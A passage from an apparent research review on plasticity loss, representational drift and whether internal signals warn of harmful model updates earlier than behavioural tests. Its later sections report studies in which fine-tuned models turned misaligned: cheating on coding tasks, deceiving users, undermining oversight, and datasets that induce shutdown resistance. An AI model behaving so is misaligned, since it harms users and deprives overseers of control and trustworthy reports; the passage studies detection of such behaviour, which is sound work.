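| Effective rank | 69.8% | 70.4% | 85.8% | 87.3% |
| Curvature rank | 73.4% | 74.6% | 82.1% | 71.7% |
| Active-unit fraction | 67.1% | 67.9% | 34.6% | 39.1% |

The active-unit fraction did worse than chance on permuted MNIST, where checkpoints with more active units tended to learn less. Curvature rank did no better than effective rank there, even though it uses the new task's loss. Effective rank was not far behind optimisation readiness on that problem, so the large advantage of optimisation readiness on slowly changing regression may not be typical.

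The test also favoured optimisation readiness. Wang and colleagues derived the measure from plain gradient descent and then used it to measure the gains, although they had trained the checkpoints with Adam. The networks were tiny, with two hidden layers of 5 units for regression and three of 100 for permuted MNIST. Their proposed future work includes larger architectures and reinforcement learning.

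Calculating optimisation readiness requires labelled examples from the new task, because there is no gradient without a target. A developer who doesn't yet know the next task therefore cannot calculate it. Wang and colleagues used 10,000 examples per task in their main test. On the regression problem, ten were enough for the measure to beat every other diagnostic. On permuted MNIST, its accuracy dropped with 1,000 or 100 examples, sometimes below that of effective rank computed from the full set.

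### Training a copy

A developer with labelled examples can also measure the gain directly by briefly training a copy of the checkpoint, as defenders of behavioural testing would suggest. This requires no theory of why networks lose plasticity, and the developer can use the optimiser, step size and number of steps planned for the real update.

The amount of computing needed depends mostly on how precise the answer has to be. One trial of 100 steps with batches of four uses only 400 training examples. Wang and colleagues ran 128 trials for each checkpoint and task and measured the loss on 10,000 examples after each trial, which takes far more computing than measuring optimisation readiness. A developer who wants to detect only a large decline could run a few trials. The start of a planned update is also a trial, so its early losses provide the measurement without extra computing.

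A small gain may reflect a hard task rather than a loss of plasticity. The developer should run the same trial from an earlier checkpoint or a freshly initialised network to tell which. A short trial can also miss problems that appear only after longer training, and a rapid fall in loss does not guarantee good answers on unseen examples. But at least in the networks that Lyle and colleagues studied, plasticity loss appeared as slower progress from the start, which a short trial can detect, rather than as an early plateau.

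Lyle and colleagues tested networks on random functions to avoid choosing one future task, but a network that is slow to fit random functions may still learn a useful task quickly. If the next task is unknown, a sensible compromise is to run trials on several realistic tasks and to track effective rank and firing rates between trials. These measures take little compute and can signal that the next trials should be run sooner.

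Such trials would be especially useful for large models, because it is unclear how far results from small networks apply to them. Lyle and colleagues found that wider networks lost less plasticity, but even the widest that fitted on one GPU still lost some. In Lewandowski and colleagues' experiments, extra width and depth only delayed the loss. But Lyle and colleagues point out that pretraining a large model on a suitable objective can make later learning faster. A language model that gets a few dozen related updates is also very different from a small classifier that has to learn 2,000 unrelated tasks.

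## Does internal change matter when outputs stay the same?

Loss of plasticity is one way a network can get worse without its current outputs showing it. Researchers disagree about how often internal change matters in this way. Some think it is usually harmless when outputs stay the same, because a large network has many equally good ways to do a task and can move between them. Others think networks with the same outputs can be organised differently, in ways that matter as soon as someone changes the network or gives it a new task.

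### Drift in the brain

The best evidence that internal change can be harmless comes from animals, which keep skills for years while the neural activity behind them changes. *Learning continually with representational drift* (van der Veldt, van de Ven et al., 2025) counts a change as representational drift only if it accumulates, which excludes fluctuations after which neurons return to their earlier activity.

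Driscoll, Pettit and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic reorganization of neuronal activity patterns in parietal cortex*, followed neurons in five mice for about a month. The mice ran through a virtual T-shaped maze where white walls meant "turn left" and black walls meant "turn right", and they performed well throughout. On a given day, about 29% of the active neurons in the posterior parietal cortex predicted the type of trial better than chance. Only about 2% of neurons did so on every day that the researchers could identify them. Most changes were gains or losses of a preference, and fewer than 5% of cells switched from one type of trial to the other. But the overall statistics of the population stayed the same, and a fixed decoder could still read the task from the population for over a week. The mice also needed this region for the task, since suppressing activity there in other mice reduced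 accuracy from about 85% to just above chance, although the effect may have spread to neighbouring areas.

In the piriform cortex, which processes smells, even the population code did not last. *Representational drift in primary olfactory cortex* (Schoonover, Ohashi and colleagues, 2020) reports recordings from 379 neurons in six mice over 32 days. The accuracy of a linear classifier trained to identify odours from activity just after the first sniff fell from 74% on the first day to 33% on the last, with chance at 25%. The similarities between the odours' representations changed too, so a later brain region could not have compensated by applying one fixed rotation. In another experiment, mice learned to flee from an odour paired with a shock and kept fleeing from it for the rest of the experiment, while its representation drifted about as fast as those of neutral odours.

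It is less clear that the mice relied on the piriform cortex, the region that drifted. Schoonover and colleagues themselves question whether it determines which odour an animal perceives. Responses in the olfactory bulb, which feeds the piriform cortex, stay relatively stable over months, according to *Stability and flexibility of odor representations in the mouse olfactory bulb*. The parietal result is stronger evidence for harmless drift because suppressing that region disrupted the behaviour.

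Van der Veldt and colleagues report that drift is greatest in the hippocampus and usually slower in areas close to sensation or movement. *Single‐Field Evolution Rule Governs the Dynamics of Representational Drift* describes how hippocampal place fields (the locations where particular cells fire) appear, vanish and move in an unchanged environment, although their overall statistics persist and some individual fields are very stable. In *Coordinated Representational Drift Across the Mouse Cortex* (2026), Peters, Hope and colleagues tracked more than 110,000 neurons in four cortical regions as mice ran through a maze over 47 days. The population's activity formed a low-dimensional shape that mirrored the layout of the maze.

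### How behaviour could survive drift

*Differential stability of task variable representations in retrosplenial cortex* gives redundancy as one possible explanation for stable behaviour. If many neurons carry the same information, some can change without affecting behaviour.

The neurons that read the drifting code may also adjust. *Stable task information from an unstable neural population* (Rule, Loback et al., 2020) analysed long-term recordings from the mouse parietal cortex and found that drift was far more constrained than chance would predict. This makes it easier to read the mouse's position and movement from a weighted sum of the neurons' activity. But part of the drift still degraded any sum with fixed weights, so the neurons reading the code would probably need to update their weights from time to time, as a developer refits a stale probe.

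Drift may be a by-product of learning. An animal or network that has mastered a task keeps adjusting its connections slightly after each experience. Later learning corrects adjustments that raise the error but not those that leave it unchanged, so the neutral ones accumulate.

*Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations* (Pashakhanloo, 2025) showed that inputs a network has learned to ignore can cause its representation to drift. In the simplest simulation, a network with 50 inputs learned to represent the 30 directions in which its inputs varied most and to suppress the other 20. After that, an input lying entirely within the 30 relevant directions or entirely within the 20 ignored ones causes no learning. But most inputs have components in both, and these inputs push the weights slightly away from the solution. Learning then brings the weights back to an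 equally good but slightly different solution, so the representation slowly rotates.

If every relevant direction has a variance of 1 and each of k ignored directions has a variance of v, Pashakhanloo's formula for this network makes the speed of rotation proportional to

η³ · k · v² / (1 − v),

where η is the learning rate. Doubling the number of ignored directions doubles the drift. Raising their variance from 0.1 to 0.2 makes it 4.5 times as fast. Three other kinds of network, two of them trained by gradient descent, also drifted faster when the ignored inputs had more variance or more dimensions. Random noise in the connections produced drift with a different geometry, so researchers may be able to use recordings to tell the two causes apart.

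Experience has a less consistent effect on drift in animals. In the piriform cortex, daily exposure to an odour slowed drift from about 0.9 to 0.4 degrees per day, until the exposure stopped. In the hippocampus, repeated exposure to an environment sped up drift, according to Khatib and co-workers (cited by van der Veldt and colleagues).

### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) makes the opposing case by comparing two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's position and outputs its colour, so the picture shows the network's output for every input. The paper also draws each hidden unit's activations as a picture in the same way, to show how the network builds up the skull.

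One of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where users bred images by choosing the ones they found interesting. An evolutionary algorithm then varied the weights and connections of the networks behind the chosen images. The site set no target. Kumar and colleagues made the other network by arranging the evolved network's architecture into regular layers, starting from new random weights, and training it with gradient descent to reproduce the finished skull.

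In the evolved network, left–right symmetry appears in an early layer and persists, and different units correspond to features such as the eyes and the mouth. In the trained network, the hidden units form an irregular patchwork, and symmetry appears only at the output. Kumar and colleagues then varied one weight at a time. In the evolved network, one weight changed the height of the mouth and another made the skull wink, but the picture remained a skull. In the trained network, changing a single weight distorted the picture and almost always broke its symmetry.

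Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because separate parts of the network do work that one shared part could do, such as drawing the two sides of the skull. It is entangled because changing one property of the output also changes others that should be independent.

Rotating a layer mixes its units, so an orderly representation can look messy if the researcher views it along the wrong axes. Kumar and colleagues therefore also changed many weights at once, in random directions. The evolved skull still varied in meaningful ways and the trained one did not, so the choice of axes probably doesn't explain the difference.

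The comparison is good evidence that networks with identical outputs can respond very differently to changes in their weights, but weaker evidence about what causes the difference. Picbreeder's users chose among mutated images for many generations, which may have favoured networks whose small changes produce coherent pictures, whereas the network trained by gradient descent was given only the finished skull as a target. Kumar and colleagues limit their claim to the conventional use of gradient descent, with a fixed architecture and a single objective, and the paper analyses only three images in depth. Changing a weight by hand also differs from learning, because training determines the direction of each change.

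The step from these small networks to large models is a hypothesis based on analogy. The paper offers some hints from language models. GPT-3, for example, correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in three out of three trials, but answered 10 instead of 9 each time for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. The model may have used different mechanisms for the two sums. But the outputs differ here, so a behavioural test would find the problem without any internal measurement. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that such signs can disappear as models grow, but argue that the fracture could remain inside.

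### A two-layer example

In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) worked out exactly how much the hidden representation can vary while the outputs stay the same in a network with two layers of weights and no activation functions. In such a network, a change in one layer can cancel a change in the other. For example, a network that copies two inputs, x₁ and x₂, to two outputs can have hidden units that compute a·x₁ and b·x₂, with outgoing weights of 1/a and 1/b. The outputs are x₁ and x₂ for any nonzero a and b. If a and b are both 1, the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) produce hidden activations of equal length. If a is 10 and b is still 1, the first activation is ten times as long as the second.

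The function can also change while the representation stays the same. Suppose a and b are both 1, and we connect each hidden unit to the other output. The network now swaps its inputs instead of copying them, but its hidden activations are unchanged.

Testing on new data can't distinguish the copying networks, because they give the same output for every input. Adding noise to the inputs doesn't help either, since the noise passes through the same overall function. But noise in the weights affects them differently. If we add independent noise with variance σ² to each of the eight weights (including those that are zero), the expected squared error, averaged over the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), is

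σ²(a² + b² + 1/a² + 1/b²) + 4σ⁴.

| | a = 1, b = 1 | a = 2, b = 1 | a = 10, b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error on any input, without noise | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected error with weight noise, σ = 0.01 | 0.0004 | 0.0006 | 0.0102 |

Large hidden activations amplify noise in the outgoing weights, and large outgoing weights amplify noise in the incoming ones. The error is smallest when the two layers are balanced, with a and b equal to 1 or −1. Rotating the hidden layer and undoing the rotation in the next layer doesn't reduce robustness, but it also doesn't change the lengths of the activations or the angles between them. Robustness to weight noise therefore determines the table of similarities between inputs.

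Braun and colleagues prove general versions of these results. Networks that do as well as possible on a second dataset, or under input noise, can still have almost any hidden representation. The researchers illustrate this with a solution whose hidden activations trace the shape of an elephant. By contrast, the solutions that are most robust to weight noise all have the same similarity table, which depends only on the training data.

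Researchers took a ReLU network trained on handwritten digits and rescaled units, added idle ones and duplicated others in ways that left every output unchanged. The altered networks had the same test error as the original, but adding noise to the weights increased their error faster.

These results support both sides of the dispute. Much internal variation has no effect while the weights stay fixed, but it can affect how well a network withstands changes to them. That effect also depends on how the weights change. If the noise in our example were proportional to each weight, a and b would cancel and all the copying networks would be equally robust. Compression and fine-tuning also change the weights, but neither adds independent noise of equal size to each one, so the theorem does not directly predict their effects.

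### Similar for which task?

Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, argue that the similarity of two representations depends on the task and on the predictor applied to them. Usable information is how much a representation can reduce uncertainty about an answer for a given type of predictor. The unit described earlier outputs 1 or −1 at random for harmful prompts and 0 for harmless ones. If half of all prompts are harmful, a linear probe that outputs probabilities gets 0 bits of usable information from this unit, while a probe that can square the activation gets the full 1 bit.

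Under this approach, two representations are functionally similar for a task if neither provides usable information about the answer that the other lacks. Researchers can test this by stitching, or connecting the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a small trained layer. They have to stitch in both directions, because one representation may contain everything in the other and more.

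The most demanding task is to reconstruct the input. If two representations are equivalent for that task, they are equivalent for every task whose answer depends only on the input, provided the predictors are flexible enough. Equivalence on one of these other tasks does not imply equivalence for reconstruction. For example, two networks may classify shapes equally well even though only one retains colour.

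Almudévar and Ortega tested these claims on 58 image models and 12,459 pairs of layers. Pairs with very similar representations nearly always worked well when stitched together, but many pairs with dissimilar representations did too. Functional similarity was almost always at least as high for 20 broad categories as for the 100 narrower classes within them. They did not test transformers, and they compared only networks of the same general type.

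Almudévar and Ortega use "function" to mean what a suitable readout could extract from the hidden layer, whereas Braun and colleagues compare the outputs of complete networks. Almudévar and Ortega's claim that similar representations guarantee similar function is therefore consistent with the copying and swapping networks, which produce different outputs from identical hidden activations. A newly trained readout could use either network's hidden activations to copy the inputs or swap them. Similarly, the copying networks with a = 1 and a = 10 are equivalent for a readout that can apply any linear map, but not for one that can only rotate.

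Together, the two papers suggest at least two ways an internal change can matter when outputs stay the same. It may remove information that a later task needs, or it may alter how the network responds when its weights change. A similarity score such as CKA does not distinguish either effect from a harmless rearrangement.

### Drift under different learning rules

Si and Qin (2026), in *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift*, studied what happens to old representations when a network learns new tasks. They trained image classifiers on 20 tasks in sequence, each with five kinds of object. After each task, they showed the network the same images from the first task and measured how far its activations had moved. They compared four ways of training:

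| Method | How it protects old tasks | Old tasks | New tasks | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | It doesn't | Quickly lost | Learned | Change came with forgetting |
| Elastic weight consolidation | Penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks | Not comparable, since the network learned later tasks poorly | Learned poorly | Almost none |
| Learning without forgetting | Trains the network to keep its earlier outputs | Partly kept | Learned | Intermediate |
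| Replay | Mixes in stored examples from earlier tasks | Best kept | Learned | Gradual |

With replay, the activations for individual images kept moving as the network learned more tasks, especially in later layers. The similarities between images changed much less, so measuring only those similarities would have shown less drift. Si and Qin also trained recurrent networks, which process inputs over time, on 18 tasks modelled on laboratory tests of cognition. With replay, accuracy on old tasks stayed at 95% or higher in almost every test. But the correlation between the first and last checkpoints fell to about 0.63 for the units' average activity and 0.43 for the time course of individual units' activity.

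Si and Qin then tried to suppress the drift by keeping replay and adding a penalty for moving the first task's representation away from its original state. A stronger penalty reduced drift and left accuracy on the first task intact, but it also lowered accuracy on new tasks. A developer who treated all drift as damage and trained against it could therefore make the network worse at learning new tasks.

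This experiment does not show that drift itself helps, because the penalty may restrict changes that learning requires, and drift may be only a side effect of those changes. Van der Veldt and colleagues likewise regard drift as a by-product of balancing stability and plasticity rather than a solution to continual learning. Si and Qin acknowledge that another way of anchoring the representation might do less harm. They also did not match the four methods for retention, new learning or total movement of the weights, so the table does not show which property of a method determines its drift.

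### What would settle the dispute

A direct test would compare checkpoints that have the same outputs but different internal organisation. The checkpoints should match on individual answers and their probabilities, including on stress tests. Some pairs could come from exact rearrangements, such as rescaled units. Others should come from ordinary training with different data orders or learning rules, because constructed networks can show that such differences are possible but can't show how often they occur in practice.

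The researcher would then do three things to both members of each pair:

- Disturb the weights, using both random noise and realistic changes such as compression, and count the answers that change.
- Freeze the hidden layers and train new readouts for tasks that neither network has seen.
- Train both networks on the same new data, then measure how quickly they learn and what they forget.

Running each pair with several random seeds would show how much of any difference is noise. Si and Qin also call for experiments that vary drift while matching retention, performance on new tasks and the distance the weights have moved. Without that last control, a researcher could mistake the effect of moving the weights further for an effect of drift.

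Developers could ignore most internal change that doesn't affect outputs if matched networks from ordinary training nearly always behaved alike in these tests. If the networks often differed, and an internal measure predicted which would do worse, that measure would meet the standard set by defenders of behavioural testing. Rescaled networks can produce the same outputs as the originals yet respond differently to weight noise or further training. Researchers don't yet know how often ordinary updates to large models produce differences big enough to matter.

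## Do internal signals warn earlier than behavioural tests?

A developer who detected a harmful internal change early would still have time to stop the update or fix its data. Several studies claim to have found signals that appear before behaviour gets worse. The measures that changed early in grokking could not have served as early warnings, because the researchers needed the finished network to calculate them.

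### The standard for a warning

Researchers have to fix the warning threshold before the run, because in hindsight it is easy to find a value that some quantity crossed shortly before a failure. They also have to report the lead time (how long before the failure the alert came) and the false-alarm rate (the share of harmless updates that triggered an alert). The internal signal has to warn earlier than the best behavioural signal that is easy to measure, and the two must be compared at the same false-alarm rate, because a looser threshold alone can make a signal seem earlier.

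False alarms matter most when harmful updates are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 updates are harmful, and a detector catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of the harmless ones. It gives 9 true alerts and about 50 false ones, so only about 15% of its alerts are correct. For half of them to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.9%. At 5%, the detector could still be useful if an alert only led to an extra hour of testing, but not if an alert cancelled the update.

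The false-alarm rate has to apply to the whole update, not to each checkpoint. If a developer checks 20 checkpoints and each has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, about 64% of harmless updates will trigger at least one. Measuring a low rate also takes many harmless updates. If none of 60 harmless updates triggers a false alarm, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 5%.

*Benchmarking Recursive-Collapse Warning Claims Under Matched False-Positive Control* (Mullett, 2026) applied a similar standard to systems that take their own outputs as input. Mullett, an independent researcher, accepted a detector only if it flagged 3–7% of the control cases, a range fixed in advance. No detector qualified, including Mullett's own, which flagged none of the 35,584 collapses in a simulation of film recommendations for 40,339 users. The three quantities behind it did differ in the predicted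 direction between users whose recommendations collapsed and the rest, but the largest difference was only 0.17 standard deviations. If the values follow a bell curve, that quantity would identify the collapsing user in a pair about 55% of the time.

### Models trained on their own output

Repeatedly training a language model on text generated by its earlier versions can make it lose rare words and ideas and eventually produce nonsense. *Silent Collapse* (Zhang, 2026) argues that the internal decline starts while the usual scores still look good.

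Zhang's main warning signal is predictive entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Zhang averaged it over 2,000 fixed prompts and dated the warning to the first generation in which it fell below half its starting value. When entropy was ambiguous, Zhang could also date the warning by how far the model's representations had moved since the previous generation. Zhang dated the start of collapse to when perplexity rose above five times its lowest value so far and never came back down.

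In five runs on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories, the median warning came at generation 4 and the median collapse at generation 6. Zhang reports that the warning came first in all five runs. However, with five runs, the reported quartiles (4–6 for the warning and 6–6 for the collapse) imply that the warning came no earlier than the collapse in at least one run. The share of synthetic text rose by 25 percentage points each generation and reached 100% at generation 4. A developer who treated that step as the warning would have had the same median lead.

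Zhang repeated the experiment with GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters. The table shows one run that collapsed and another in which 10% of the training text was real:

| Generation | Entropy, collapsed run | Perplexity, collapsed run | Entropy, 10% real text | Perplexity, 10% real text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.48 | 30.9 | 3.48 | 30.9 |
| 1 | 3.07 | 25.7 | 2.15 | 27.8 |
| 2 | 2.64 | 23.0 | 1.69 | 32.9 |
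| 3 | 2.12 | 25.2 | 1.71 | 34.0 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 50.1 | 1.79 | 33.8 |
| 7 | 0.87 | 130.0 | 1.98 | 31.9 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 208.0 | 2.21 | 29.7 |

The collapsed run's entropy first fell below 1.74, half its starting value, at generation 4, when perplexity had already risen from 23.0 to 50.1. By Zhang's definitions, this warning came three generations before the failure, because perplexity did not pass 115, five times its minimum, until generation 7. But a fivefold rise in perplexity is a stricter threshold than a halving of entropy. If failure is instead defined as a doubling of perplexity, it occurs in the same generation as the warning.

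The run with 10% real text fell below the entropy threshold at generation 2 but did not collapse, so the alert was a false alarm. A threshold of 1.5 would have avoided it and still flagged the collapsed run at generation 4, but choosing that value after seeing both runs relies on hindsight. No entropy threshold could have flagged the collapsed run before generation 4 without also flagging the run with real text, because the run with real text had lower entropy in generations 1 to 3.

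Predictive entropy is also an output statistic, since anyone with access to the model's token probabilities can calculate it. The movement of the representations is an internal measure, but Zhang's onset rule relies mainly on entropy, so the reported lead is weak evidence of what the internal measure adds.

Zhang also used entropy to control training by lowering the share of synthetic text as entropy fell. This prevented collapse in all five TinyStories runs, with a final perplexity of 11.91. A fixed synthetic share of 27%, the adaptive method's average, did slightly better, at 10.94. Shuffling the adaptive schedule gave 11.56. Reducing synthetic text clearly helped, but there is no sign that entropy helped to time the reduction. Zhang replies that a developer would not know the right fixed share in advance and that adaptation should help when data quality changes over time. The TinyStories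 experiments did not test such changes.

One of Zhang's results fits the idea of hidden damage better. Given a small amount of real data, checkpoints from generations 2 and 4 of one run recovered to perplexities of 63.9 and 57.3, while those from generations 6 and 8 reached only 92.0 and 123.9. But the checkpoint from generation 4, the median generation at which the warning appeared, recovered better than the one from generation 2.

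Other output statistics may warn as early. *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025) tracked calibration error, the gap between how confident a model is and how often it is right. With 30% synthetic data, the gap grew from 0.08 to 0.14 after one round of training, but accuracy did not fall until after the second. An internal signal for this kind of decline would need to beat both calibration error and perplexity.

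### Emergent misalignment and a disputed transition

In 2025, Betley and co-workers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on programming tasks answered with insecure code and found that it also behaved badly on unrelated requests. This spread of bad behaviour from narrow training is called emergent misalignment. In later work at OpenAI, a model trained on incorrect car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for ways to make money quickly.

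Turner et al. (2025) claimed that a sudden internal change accompanies this shift. They fine-tuned models with a rank-1 LoRA, the smallest possible, which adds multiples of a single direction to the output of one weight matrix. According to the summary of their results in *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026), models from several families learned the direction for misalignment within a narrow window of training steps, and the transition appeared in both the weights and the behaviour.

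The test for such a transition measures how sharply the adapter's path turns. It uses the cosine of the angle between vₜ₋₅ − vₜ and vₜ₊₅ − vₜ, where vₜ is the adapter's direction at step t. The cosine is −1 if the path continues straight, 0 if it turns at a right angle and 1 if it doubles back, so a sudden peak marks a sharp turn.

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) looked for this peak in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. They trained the model on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again, and also tried the reverse order. One version used a single rank-1 adapter and another used rank-32 adapters throughout the model. To measure behaviour, they sampled 50 answers to each of eight harmless questions and had GPT-4o-mini score each answer from 0 to 100. They counted an answer as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

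The model did become misaligned, but Rao and colleagues found no reproducible transition that predicted it. With the rank-1 adapter, the path turned sharply at about step 200 of the first phase, but they saw no link between this turn and the misalignment rate. The sharp turn did not recur in later phases, and the path wavered whether the model was getting better or worse. The gradient norm, which measures the size of the correction at each step, had one clear peak in the first phase, at about step 200, which they regard as spurious. It also jumped when they switched from risky to safe data, which would have been a false alarm.

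They also found that their first results on recovery were misleading. Just 40 safe examples seemed to realign the model and protect it from later bad training, but the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once the lengths matched, the model could become misaligned again.

This is a reason to doubt that the transition is general, but it does not refute Turner and co-workers. Rao and colleagues focused on one model and one dataset, whereas the original claim covered several model families. Unless a figure reference is wrong, they also compare the rank-1 peak with misalignment rates from the rank-32 version. Before they matched the answer lengths, the model stayed aligned through the second round of risky training, so if the weight measurements come from those runs, we should not expect a transition in that round. However, the difference in length cannot explain the results of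 the first phase, which used only risky answers.

Researchers do not yet know whether a sharp turn reliably accompanies misalignment or, if it does, which comes first. A transition that coincides with the change in behaviour gives no advance warning. Arnold and Lörch (2025) make the stronger claim that behaviour changes well after the gradient norm peaks. *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* also summarises this claim. To use the peak as a warning, a developer would need to know how often it appears in harmless runs.

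One difficulty is working out when behaviour changed. Counting answers below a cut-off can make a gradual decline look sudden, as exact-match scores did for gradual gains in ability. The apparent date also depends on which questions are asked. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, combined three topics with four tasks, such as giving advice and summarising. Misalignment spread more strongly to prompts that shared the training data's task than to prompts that shared its topic. A few general questions may therefore detect misalignment late, which would overstate how early an internal signal warns. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), a low overall rate of misalignment can also hide large shifts in particular behaviours.

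### A feature that rises while the score is zero

The best-known claim of an early internal warning comes from Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's activations and looked for features that became more active after training on bad examples. They steered the model with 1,000 candidates and kept the ten that controlled misalignment best. The strongest, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, responds to quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding it made the original model misbehave, and subtracting it suppressed misbehaviour in the fine-tuned models.

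They then varied the share of bad examples in training sets of 6,000. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice examples or 75% of the code examples were bad. At 5%, the misalignment score was still zero, but the toxic persona feature was clearly more active.

The internal signal's lead here is measured in the share of bad data, not in time, because each mixture produced a different finished model. If the model trained on 5% bad data never misbehaves, an alert about that model is a false alarm, although it correctly indicates that the training data contain something bad. The researchers also did not fix a threshold in advance. The feature's activity perfectly separated the aligned models they examined from the misaligned ones, but they had chosen the feature by studying misaligned models.

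A model trained to cheat on programming tasks provides better evidence. It scored 0% on the main misalignment test, yet its toxic persona feature had become more active, and in other tests it deceived users and undermined oversight more often. The feature's activity was therefore a sign of a real problem that the main test missed, though broader behavioural tests also detected it. Wang and colleagues describe their case as relatively easy because they knew the bad behaviour beforehand and could readily elicit it. They leave open whether the method can find problems before they appear.

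### Forecasts made before training

A forecast from the training data would give the earliest warning, because the developer could change the data before training. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) tried this with preference data, in which each prompt has a preferred and a rejected answer. The study calculated how strongly each feature differed between the two answers and used this to predict which features would change in the model's own answers after training. The predictions closely matched the results (R² = 0.9). This is probably the clearest success at predicting changes in advance, but the predicted changes are in features, and most of these changes may be harmless. A pattern that made up only about 0.1% of the data produced no noticeable change, so a developer who acted on every predicted change would get false alarms.

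Chen and colleagues (2025) made a similar forecast with persona vectors, which are directions in activation space for traits such as flattery. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) says they found a strong correlation between how training data project onto these vectors and how behaviour later changes, but a correlation does not give the false-alarm rate. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) measured activations after training, in 24 fine-tuned versions of one model. A drift common to all of them made up about half of each activation shift, so a monitor that reacted only to the size of the shift would flag almost any fine-tuning. Only one of six groups of traits seen in behaviour reappeared in the activations more clearly than chance would predict.

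Activations can also help predict which questions a fine-tuned model will answer badly. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded a model's activations for each question before harmful fine-tuning. These activations predicted 20–50% of the variation in alignment scores afterwards. The raw pretrained model's scores correlated with the later ones at about 0.3 on average, which corresponds to about 9% of the variation. But the researchers fitted the predictor to the fine-tuned model's scores on other questions, so it could not have provided a warning before fine-tuning. They also found that misalignment usually increased as training loss fell, and developers already record that loss.

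Internal signals have predicted behaviour better than a simpler text-based measure in at least one comparison. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) studied models trained with an instruction that asks for the bad behaviour, so that they behave well without it. Some other prompts can bring the behaviour back. A prompt's similarity to the original instruction in activation space was a better predictor of whether it would do so than its similarity in wording. This could help a tester choose prompts, but only once the developer knows what behaviour to look for. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), by contrast, an AI system predicted how editing a prompt would change a model's behaviour no better with activation-based tools than from the transcript alone. The same kinds of tools had helped in audits of narrowly fine-tuned models.

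Reading the training data is another alternative to measuring internal signals. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) built 6,575 small datasets that look ordinary but cause at least one of eight unexpected behaviours, such as resisting shutdown. They asked machine learning researchers and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to predict the effects of 64 of them. The researchers were right 63% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 86%, while chance was 50% because most of the datasets cause several of the behaviours. Always answering that the model would resist shutdown would have scored about 67%, more than the researchers did. GPT-5.6 Sol also named the behaviour that the dataset was designed to cause in 57% of cases, against 12.5% by chance, so it was doing more than repeating a common answer.

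The remaining option that needs little compute is a short trial run. *TuneAhead* (Luo, Long and colleagues, 2026) combined descriptions of a dataset with measurements from a brief standard training run. Across more than 1,300 runs, this method predicted the model's final performance better than extrapolating from the early part of training. Like optimisation readiness, the method forecasts how well training will go, and predicting harmful side effects may require other measurements.

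### An experiment that would decide

Researchers could settle much of this by defining every signal in advance and following several hundred updates as they happen. The collection that Ye and colleagues released could supply many of the harmful updates, but each would need several training runs because some side effects do not reappear on retraining. The harmless updates should include ones that change the model a lot, so that a detector cannot succeed just by detecting that training took place. With 100 harmful and 400 harmless updates in the final test, the standard error would be about 3 percentage points for a detection rate of 90% and 1 point for a false-alarm rate of 5%.

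At the same checkpoints in every run, the researchers would record internal signals such as persona features, turns in the adapter's path and refitted probes. They would also record simpler alternatives: training loss, output entropy, calibration error, answers to prompts that share the task of the training data, and a language model's prediction from reading those data. They would use a separate group of updates to set each threshold at a 5% false-alarm rate per update. They would then keep the thresholds fixed for the final test, which should include models and behaviours absent from that group. A larger behavioural test, with different prompts and judges, would determine which updates were harmful and when the harm began.

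The researchers would then compare the best combination of low-compute signals with the same combination plus the internal signals, at equal false-alarm rates and similar compute. If adding the internal signals helped detect more harmful updates, or detect them at earlier checkpoints, developers would have good reason to monitor those signals during training. If it didn't help, developers could use the low-compute signals for early warning and internal measurements to investigate what an update had changed.

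## Judging whether a change is adaptation, degradation or neither

After training a new checkpoint, a developer must decide whether to release it and whether to start the next round of training from it. Both decisions depend on which results would count as degradation.

An update is an adaptation if the system improves on its new task and keeps the older abilities that its users still need. It is a degradation if the system lastingly loses one of those abilities, becomes less robust to unusual inputs, or, when its developer plans to train it further, gets worse at learning. It is harmless drift if the internal structure changes more than it would in ordinary training but the system's abilities, robustness and trainability stay intact. If the evidence is too noisy or incomplete to choose between these, the verdict is undetermined.

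The same update can be an adaptation in one respect and a degradation in another, so developers should judge each ability separately. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) argues that researchers have to assess stability and plasticity together over time, because a method can preserve old abilities by restricting new learning. In the experiments in *Re-Evaluating Continual Learning with Few-Shot Adaptation* (2026), for example, elastic weight consolidation kept performance on earlier tasks roughly constant, but on longer task sequences the networks became much worse at learning later tasks from a few examples.

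Whether drift is harmless also depends on what else uses the model's activations, because drift that never changes the model's own outputs can still break a system connected to it. Many search systems store a representation of every document and compare new queries with the stored ones. If an update moves the representations, the operator may have to recompute the whole store. *RAGFlip* (2026), a study of upgrades to such systems, cites work by Shen and co-workers, who avoided recomputing by training new models to produce representations comparable with the old model's. A frozen safety probe also depends on the activations, so drift can break it too.

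### What it takes to call an ability intact

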